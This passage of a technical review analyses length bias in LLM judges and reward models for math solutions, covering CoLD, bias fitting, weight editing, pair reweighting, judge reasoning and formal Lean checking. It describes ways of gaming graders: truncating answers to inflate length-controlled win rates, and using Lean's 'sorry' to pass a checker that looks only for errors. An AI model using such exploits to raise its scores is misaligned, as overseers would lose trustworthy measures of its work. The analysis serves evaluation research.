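Calibration reverses the grader's original ranking, so the wrong solution now scores above the correct one. Long solutions had generally scored lower because their problems were harder, but the calibration corrected for this as if it were a bias against length. Comparing solutions only with others to the same problem would avoid this particular error.

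A length-controlled win rate can go wrong in a similar way if a solver gives up on difficult problems. Suppose it writes full solutions to 30% of the problems, each as long as the baseline's, and wins half of those comparisons. On the other 70% it writes one line and loses, so its raw win rate is 15%. The regression can attribute every loss on the short answers to their length, and would then predict a 50% win rate at equal length.

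Dubois and colleagues showed that a cheater could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length. This reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A solver that gives up on hard problems could benefit in the same way without anyone trying to cheat.

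### A test on math solutions

Zheng and colleagues took the PRM they had trained on PRM800K and tried both corrections from Huang, Qiu and colleagues on it. They used the same 16 candidates per problem as in their other selection tests.

| Solver and correction | Competition problems: correct (%) | Average length chosen | Word problems: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B**: none | 44.8 | 555.7 | 71.0 |
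| Local average | 40.4 | 608.5 | 70.4 |
| Locally weighted regression | 39.0 | 590.7 | 69.6 |
| **MetaMath-Mistral-7B**: none | 37.0 | 555.2 | 59.5 |
| Local average | 33.2 | 609.9 | 56.3 |
| Locally weighted regression | 29.6 | 507.3 | 52.7 |
| **MuggleMath 13B**: none | 30.4 | 411.1 | 59.1 |
| Local average | 27.4 | 440.8 | 55.3 |
| Locally weighted regression | 23.5 | 470.5 | 50.7 |

Accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons. The comparisons share the same PRM and problems, so they are not independent, but such a consistent drop is unlikely to be due to chance. On the competition problems with Llama 3 70B, the losses of 4.4 and 5.8 percentage points are 22 and 29 problems out of 500.

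Zheng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 47.2% over the two sets of problems for locally weighted regression with Llama 3 70B, but the two accuracies, 39.0% and 69.6%, average 54.3%. The uncorrected PRM averaged 57.9%, so the loss is 3.6 points, not the 10.7 implied by the reported average.

On the competition problems, the corrected PRM chose longer solutions in five of six cases. If the correction had taken deserved credit away from long correct solutions, the PRM should have chosen shorter ones. The result better fits the other error, in which mixing easy and hard problems makes length look like a disadvantage and the correction compensates by favoring longer solutions. Zheng and colleagues don't describe how they fitted the corrections, so this explanation is a guess. Refitting them after subtracting each problem's average score and length would test it.

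Small errors in the fitted curve may also have contributed. An error of a few hundredths can reverse the order of two candidates that score 0.97 and 0.96, but would matter much less in a chatbot ranking, which averages over hundreds of answers.

These results are evidence against applying the two corrections to a PRM in this way, but they don't show that every length correction fails in mathematics. In the same comparison, a fixed penalty on length led to shorter choices and left Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the competition problems unchanged.

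### Adding correctness to the regression

Including correctness in the regression would solve part of the problem. The regression would then estimate the length effect by comparing equally correct solutions, which is much closer to the definition of length bias.

For the biased grader in the 200-solution example, a linear regression on length alone estimates a length effect of 25 points. Adding correctness to the regression reduces the estimate to 6.3 points. This is a weighted average of the true effects, which are zero for correct solutions and 20 points for wrong ones. Subtracting 6.3 points from the score of every long solution would therefore leave most of the bias among wrong solutions and create a small penalty for long correct ones.

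A regression with a separate length effect for wrong solutions would recover both values exactly, but applying it requires knowing whether a solution is wrong, which is what the grader is supposed to determine. Someone with the answer key could use this regression to audit a grader, but it can't help choose among unlabelled solutions or supply a training reward. The simpler version with one length effect needs labels only for the sample used to fit it, so it is more practical but less accurate.

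Either the AlpacaEval or the Arena regression could include the difference in correctness between two solutions as an extra feature. The final score must keep that term and drop the one for length. Dropping both would compare the solvers as if they were right equally often.

Human marks for the whole argument would be better labels than matching final answers, which can miss gaps in short solutions. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what judges respond to into "desirability", which includes correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which depends on length. The two are hard to separate in a proof, because supplying a missing lemma adds information and can also make the proof correct.

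The regression could also use Petrov and colleagues' concision ratio instead of raw length, so that the correction would penalise a proof for padding but not for needing many steps.

### Length-controlled scores on math benchmarks

A benchmark with known final answers hardly needs a length-controlled score, because its accuracy figure barely depends on how long the solutions are. It can report length separately, as Zheng and colleagues do. RM-Bench and RewardMATH account for length when choosing the solutions to compare, so they don't need to estimate its effect afterwards.

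The Arena approach could extend to mathematics, and Arena announced that it would add sentiment control to all categories of its leaderboard. But a style-controlled ranking of math answers would still be based on which answers people preferred, and voters can easily miss an error in a long solution.

Length control would be more useful when LLM judges mark proofs, which have no simple answer key. Running a judge on all of Dekoninck and colleagues' corpus would test it for length bias. It would also give an estimate of the length effect to subtract from the judge's scores, based on comparing proofs of the same problem that received the same human verdict. That estimate would apply only to that judge and that kind of proof.

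## Which changes to the grader reduce the bias?

Several methods make a grader less likely to choose long solutions, and some also help it choose correct ones more often. The best documented in mathematics is CoLD. In one test, it raised the share of a process reward model's chosen solutions that were correct from 44.8% to 49.2% and cut their average length by 44%. Editing or retraining a general reward model can also reduce its preference for elaborate wrong solutions, although this can reduce its accuracy somewhat elsewhere. Judges are often more accurate when they reason first or have a reference solution, but there is little evidence that either reduces length bias. Formal proof checking removes the bias from the verdict on the proof, though people or models still have to check that the program verified the right statement.

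### How CoLD corrects a step's score

Zheng and colleagues' method, CoLD, first applies a length penalty that deducts a fixed amount for every token in a step. It then adds a second model, the bias estimator, to detect what a token count misses, such as redundant phrases and wordy transitions. The estimator has 0.5 billion parameters, compared with the PRM's 7 billion, and is meant to give a wordy step a high value whether or not the step is correct.

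Zheng and colleagues scramble the estimator's input to stop it from judging the mathematics. They shift each token's ID number in the model's vocabulary by a random amount, up to five places, which replaces most tokens with different ones but leaves the length unchanged. Without the scrambling, CoLD's accuracy on Llama 3 70B's solutions fell by 2.0 percentage points on competition problems and 2.4 on word problems.

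The PRM and the estimator then train together on one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+0.1\,\rho_r^2-0.5\,\rho_b^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for predicting the correctness labels from the product of the two models' outputs. In the other terms, $\rho_r$ is the correlation between step length and the PRM's score, and $\rho_b$ is the correlation between step length and the estimator's output. Training therefore pushes the PRM's correlation with length towards zero and makes the estimator's output correlate with length.

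The loss also penalises a correlation that exists only because correct steps are longer, but the penalty is small. A correlation of 0.2 adds only 0.004 to the loss.

When the PRM grades a solution, each step's final score is

$$r^*=r\,\sigma(b)-c\,\sigma(b)-\alpha\ell=(r-c)\,\sigma(b)-\alpha\ell,$$

where $r$ is the PRM's score, $\sigma(b)$ is the estimator's output squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and $\ell$ is the step's length in tokens. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two corrections. This is the subtraction from the causal graph, with the estimator and the penalty standing in for the score that length alone would earn.

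With $c=1.1$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the settings for Llama 3 70B's solutions, padding two steps might have these effects (the inputs are invented):

| Step | $r$ | $\sigma(b)$ | Tokens | $r^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 0.90 | 0.26 | 40 | −0.056 |
| Good, padded | 0.93 | 0.33 | 80 | −0.064 |
| Doubtful, short | 0.30 | 0.26 | 40 | −0.212 |
| Doubtful, padded | 0.33 | 0.33 | 80 | −0.262 |

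Padding raises the PRM's own score by 0.03 for both steps but lowers the final score, by 0.050 for the doubtful step and 0.008 for the good one. The drop is larger for the doubtful step because the estimator's output is multiplied by $r-c$, which is further from zero when $r$ is low. Penalizing doubtful steps more is useful if padding mainly helps wrong steps.

The correction works this way only if $c$ is larger than the PRM's score. For solutions by MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the best of the tested values was $c=0.7$. At that setting, a higher estimator output raises the final score of any step that the PRM scores above 0.7, so the estimator rewards wordiness in the steps that the PRM scores highest. Zheng and colleagues recommend $c=1.1$ as a setting that works reasonably well for all their solvers.

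### Whether CoLD chooses better solutions

Zheng and colleagues tested CoLD by using the PRM to choose one of 16 solutions to each problem, where each solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step. The table shows results before and after the correction. They tested the two strongest solvers only on the competition problems (MATH500).

| Solver | Competition problems: correct (%) | Average length | Word problems: correct (%) | Average length |
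|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuggleMath 13B | 30.4 → 31.4 | 411 → 309 | 59.1 → 60.3 | 288 → 243 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0 → 37.2 | 555 → 376 | 59.5 → 61.4 | 336 → 239 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.8 → 49.2 | 556 → 313 | 71.0 → 73.8 | 325 → 203 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 85.2 → 90.4 | 1,051 → 755 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.6 → 91.6 | 954 → 646 | – | – |

On the 500 competition problems, CoLD led to 22 more correct answers with Llama 3 70B, but only 5 more with MuggleMath and 1 more with MetaMath. The smallest gains could be chance. For a version without joint training, the paper marks a rise from 30.4% to 31.0% as statistically significant. That is a gain of 3 problems, which would not be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided paired test even if no answer had changed from right to wrong.

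The drop in length could come largely from choosing fewer padded copies, because half of the 16 candidates were artificially lengthened. Suppose an original solution has 300 tokens and its padded copy has 600. A PRM that chooses the two equally often averages 450 tokens, and one that always chooses the original averages 300, with the same accuracy. Ordinary candidates don't come in such pairs, so CoLD might shorten the chosen solutions less in normal use. If the padded copies preserve the originals' answers, the higher accuracy must come from choosing different solutions, not just unpadded versions of the same ones.

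Zheng and colleagues also added the estimator and the penalty to three existing PRMs without retraining them. Training the estimator took about three hours on one consumer graphics card. Across three solvers and two sets of problems, the chosen solutions became shorter in all 18 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 12, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 1. The largest gain was from 45.0% to 49.0%, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on Llama 3 70B's solutions to the competition problems. EurusPRM-Stage1 reached 49.0% on the same solutions without the correction, so switching to a better PRM can improve accuracy as much as debiasing a weaker one.

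CoLD's PRM can still find errors. On ProcessBench, where a grader has to identify the first wrong step, it had an average F1 score of 60.9. F1 here is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with wrong final answers and one on solutions with right final answers. A Qwen PRM of the same size, also trained on the human labels in PRM800K, scored 56.5. There is no score for the same PRM without CoLD, so it is unclear how much debiasing contributed.

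The evidence that CoLD reduces length bias in the strict sense is a plot in which the scores of original and lengthened steps lie closer together after the correction. Zheng and colleagues don't report the average difference before or after. They also found that a solver trained with CoLD was more accurate and wrote shorter solutions than one trained against the uncorrected PRM, but they show this only in a chart, and the paper names two different solvers for the experiment.

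### What a plain length penalty does

Removing parts of CoLD gives the following results for Llama 3 70B's solutions to the competition problems:

| Correction | Correct (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 556 |
| Length penalty | 44.8 or 43.2 | 495 |
| Estimator | 44.8 | 525 |
| Estimator and length penalty | 48.0 | 370 |
| Estimator and joint training | 48.2 | 495 |
| All three | 49.2 | 313 |

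The paper gives two accuracy figures for the length penalty alone, 44.8% in its main results and 43.2% in its table of components. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because both tables give 71.5% on the word problems and an average of 58.2% over the two sets of problems, which fits 44.8% but not 43.2%. Zheng and colleagues rely on the lower figure when they conclude that a length penalty alone can reduce accuracy by removing useful reasoning. In the other five comparisons, the penalty raised or lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The evidence therefore suggests that a mild penalty shortens the chosen solutions with little effect on accuracy.

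Neither the penalty nor the separately trained estimator seems to have improved accuracy on its own, but together they raised it by 3.2 points. The estimator may help by making the penalty stronger relative to the PRM's score. Multiplying that score by $\sigma(b)$ shrinks the differences between steps, while the penalty per token stays the same. If $\sigma(b)$ is 0.3, a lead of 0.01 in the PRM's score shrinks to 0.003, and 30 extra tokens cancel it instead of 100. A plain penalty about three times as strong might then achieve much of the same gain. The paper doesn't report testing stronger plain penalties, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the estimator detecting wordiness.

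Too strong a penalty can make accuracy worse than no correction. With the full method, raising $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut accuracy on Llama 3 70B's competition solutions from 49.2% to 38.8%. The best strength also depends on the problems. For MetaMath-Mistral-7B, raising $\alpha$ to 0.001 increased accuracy on the competition problems from 37.2% to 38.8% but lowered it on the word problems from 61.4% to 56.9%. Zheng and colleagues tried these settings on the test problems, so their best results may be slightly inflated.

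### When the effect of length is not a straight line

A grader can favour a particular length even when its scores have no overall correlation with length. Suppose solutions of 100, 200 and 300 tokens are equally good but score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The correlation is zero, but the 200-token solution scores 0.3 higher than the others. A penalty per token cannot remove that advantage, and neither can training that only pushes the correlation with length to zero.

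Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, deal with this by learning how the bias varies with length. They first train an ordinary reward model, which acquires a length bias, and then train a small neural network to predict the reward from length alone. They then continue to train the reward model on human preferences while penalising any correlation between its score and the small network's prediction. They alternate between the two models, training each for eight steps at a time, so that the network's predictions keep up with changes in the bias.

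The fitted curves rose steeply for short answers, levelled off for long ones, and in some cases then fell slightly. A fixed deduction per token would therefore take too much from very long answers or too little from short ones.

After debiasing, the reward model agreed with people more often when they had chosen the shorter answer and less often when they had chosen the longer one. Its overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues attribute this to the model losing a shortcut, since people chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs and favoring length would often match their choice. That is plausible, but some of those longer answers may have been better, and preference data cannot distinguish them from answers chosen for their length.

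The method was trained and tested on general conversation, and the experiments include no dedicated math benchmark. A fall in accuracy would be easier to interpret on math solutions with known answers. In mathematics, the small network would learn any link between length and correctness along with the bias.

### Editing a trained reward model

*BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the last layer's weights in a reward model after training. The model turns each answer into a long list of numbers $h$, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

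It first finds a direction $C$ in which the numbers change as an attribute such as length changes. To learn the attributes, it uses natural differences between answers and, for most of them, rewrites that deliberately add or remove the attribute. It then subtracts part of the weights $w$ that lies along this direction:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

At $\lambda=1$, moving along $C$ no longer changes the new score. The method tunes $\lambda$ for each attribute so that accuracy on a separate set of preferences doesn't fall by more than a fixed amount.

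The edit can also weaken the reward model's response to correctness. Suppose $h$ contains two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, with weights $w=(1,\,0.5)$. If the direction is pure length, $C=(0,1)$, the edit gives $w'=(1,\,0)$, which is ideal. But if longer answers in the data are also more often correct, the direction might be $C=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The edit then gives $w'=(0.4,\,-0.3)$, so the reward model loses more than half of its response to correctness and starts to penalise length. The limit on lost accuracy guards against this only if the preference data contain enough mathematics to reveal the damage.

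The paper tests the method on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong solution is the more elaborate one. The table compares its accuracy in mathematics with that of the same reward models after training on additional preference pairs.

| Reward model | Original | Further training | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 49.0 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 25.7 | 30.6 | 28.6 |
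| RM-Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.8 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 31.4 | 37.1 | 46.8 |
| Average | 40.9 | 46.1 | 48.0 |

The edit raised accuracy by 7 points on average, but three of the five models still chose the wrong solution more often than the correct one. Editing required fewer resources than further training and was slightly more effective on average.

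InternLM2-7B, which had little style bias in mathematics, became slightly worse on math, probably because the method chose one set of edits for the whole benchmark and the bias is much stronger in chat. The same edits raised the model's accuracy on Hard chat comparisons from 19.1% to 39.9%. Choosing the edits separately for math solutions might avoid the loss.

The paper does not report Easy or Normal accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from a new preference for short solutions. The method also used the benchmark's own answers to select its edits, though not the labels showing which were correct.

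### Reweighting the training pairs

If the bias comes from preference data, giving some pairs more weight and others less may prevent it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) chooses the weights by measuring how each training pair affects the loss on RM-Bench. The researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the versions that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve the model's performance on those comparisons.

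They collected these relationships in a matrix $\chi$, with a column for each of 74,508 training pairs, and gave pair $j$ the weight

$$w_j=1+k\,(\chi^{+}t)_j.$$

Here $t$ is the change the researchers want in the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix (which turns a desired change in losses into a change in weights), and $k$ sets the strength. Their main target raised the Easy loss and lowered the other two. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, then retrained the reward model with the new weights.

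In mathematics, the average accuracies over five training runs were:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 88.7 | 60.6 | 21.4 | 56.9 |
| New weights | 77.3 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 57.0 |

The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, which reflects how often style decides the result, shrank from 67 points to 42. Mean accuracy stayed the same because the gain on Hard comparisons offset the losses on the others. Accuracy on Normal comparisons, where both solutions have the same style, fell by 2.2 points (standard error 0.7), so the new weights seem to have made the reward model slightly worse at judging the mathematics.

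Pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer got lower weights, but length explained only a small part of the variation in weights (correlation −0.23). Reweighting the pairs by length alone overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the weights had almost no relation to headings, bullets or numbered lists, so the method probably did little to reduce formatting bias separately from length.

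Outside mathematics, the main target also reduced accuracy on Easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety questions that a model should answer. A full answer to such a question is longer than a refusal, so penalising length discourages the correct response. A second target, which set a separate goal for each subject, raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

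RM-Bench was used both to set the target and to measure the result, so the gains may be smaller on other tests. But the full results also show where the reward model got worse, which Hard accuracy alone would not show.

### Letting a judge reason first

An LLM judge that works through a problem before giving its verdict may rely less on how a solution looks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on RewardBench by switching the reasoning mode of small Qwen3 models on and off. In the length-bias test, where another model made the rejected answer more verbose, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without.

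The paper calls these figures consistency, defined as how often the judge gives the same verdict when the two answers swap places. Consistency in that sense is a poor measure of length bias, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. But the caption of the results table refers to accuracy, and the figures for added verbosity make more sense as the share of cases where the judge still chose the better answer.

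The 83.5% and 73.9% are averages over two categories. Chat Hard contains difficult general questions, and Reasoning contains math and code. If the figures are accuracies, they can be compared with the same judge's accuracy on the ordinary benchmark:

| Judge | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, ordinary answers | 60.1 | 77.1 |
| Without reasoning, rejected answer lengthened | 59.5 | 88.3 |
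| With reasoning, ordinary answers | 78.8 | 96.1 |
| With reasoning, rejected answer lengthened | 71.9 | 95.1 |

The judge with reasoning was more accurate in every case, but it wasn't clearly less sensitive to length. On Chat Hard, its accuracy was 7 points lower with lengthened answers, while the judge without reasoning lost less than 1 point. In the Reasoning category, the judge without reasoning was 11 points more accurate with lengthened answers. It may have penalized the padding, which would have raised its accuracy because the padding was always in the worse answer. The difference may also come from the questions, which weren't the same in the two tests. Jayarao and colleagues drew the questions for the bias tests from a sample of 1,000, and for the verbosity test they used only those with verifiable answers.

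The 10-point advantage therefore shows that reasoning made the judge better, and a better judge makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Showing that reasoning reduces length bias would require each judge's verdicts on the same pairs before and after lengthening, with separate results for mathematics. Reasoning can also make a judge worse in other ways, as it greatly increased how often Qwen2.5 7B accepted answers with no mathematics in them.

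### Reference solutions and rubrics

A reference solution gives the judge something to check besides the presentation, and a rubric specifies what deserves credit. Jayarao and colleagues also tested both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference answers, and the rubrics varied by part of RewardBench but not by problem. The table gives accuracy in the Reasoning category.

| Judge | No help | With reference | With rubric | With reasoning |
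|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.1 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

References improved the two larger judges by almost 9 points, while rubrics made little difference. Reasoning helped much more than either, but used about 2.5 times as much computation as the plain 4-billion-parameter judge. Grading with a reference used about 1.6 times as much computation as grading without help, not counting the work of writing the reference.

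These figures measure overall accuracy, and Jayarao and colleagues didn't repeat the verbosity test with references or rubrics, so their results don't show whether either reduces length bias. References may also help less with proofs than with answers that a judge can compare directly. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study of competition proofs, giving judges a reference solution hardly changed their accuracy.

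A rubric written for a particular problem could limit the benefit of padding, because each required step earns marks only once. If a proof needs a base case and an inductive step, stating the base case three times should earn no more than stating it once. But a long solution can mention every item on the rubric without proving any of them, and a careless judge may give credit for the mention. In the benchmark by Gonzalez and colleagues, marking was still generous with rubrics, and two judges' marks still had a small correlation with LaTeX density.

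If the same judge graded matched rewrites of wrong proofs with and without the rubric, the results would show whether the rubric reduces length bias, which a test of overall accuracy can't show.

### What formal proofs avoid and what they leave open

When a program checks a proof written in Lean, length, extra true lemmas, comments and elegant wording do not affect the verdict, although a very long proof may exceed the program's limits on time or memory. Layout matters only where Lean's grammar requires it, such as in the indentation of lines.

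Even a grader that uses Lean needs an explicit rule for blank answers. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands for a missing proof. A file containing it produces a warning but no error, so a grader that checks only for errors would accept a theorem with no proof. Rejecting files that use "sorry" or unapproved axioms prevents this.

The program checks the formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. If a translation requires a number to be both greater than 2 and less than 1, no such number exists, and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Other errors are harder to notice. For example, $2-3$ is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a statement involving subtraction may not mean what a reader expects. A person or an LLM judge therefore has to compare the formal statement with the problem. An LLM judge could still be biased by the statement's length or by reassuring comments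 beside it, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so there is less text to mislead the judge.

Most solutions are in ordinary language, and translating them for the program can introduce a bias against longer solutions. Suppose a model translates each correct step successfully 98% of the time, and a single failure makes the program reject the proof. A correct proof with 10 steps would then pass 82% of the time, but one with 40 steps would pass only 45% of the time. The model may also fill a gap in the original argument, in which case the program approves a better proof than the solver wrote.

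A formal check gives no partial credit, so a nearly complete proof fails just as a hopeless one does. It also doesn't assess whether a person could follow the argument. A human or a model still has to grade partial progress and clarity, and a model that does so should be tested for length and formatting bias like any other judge.
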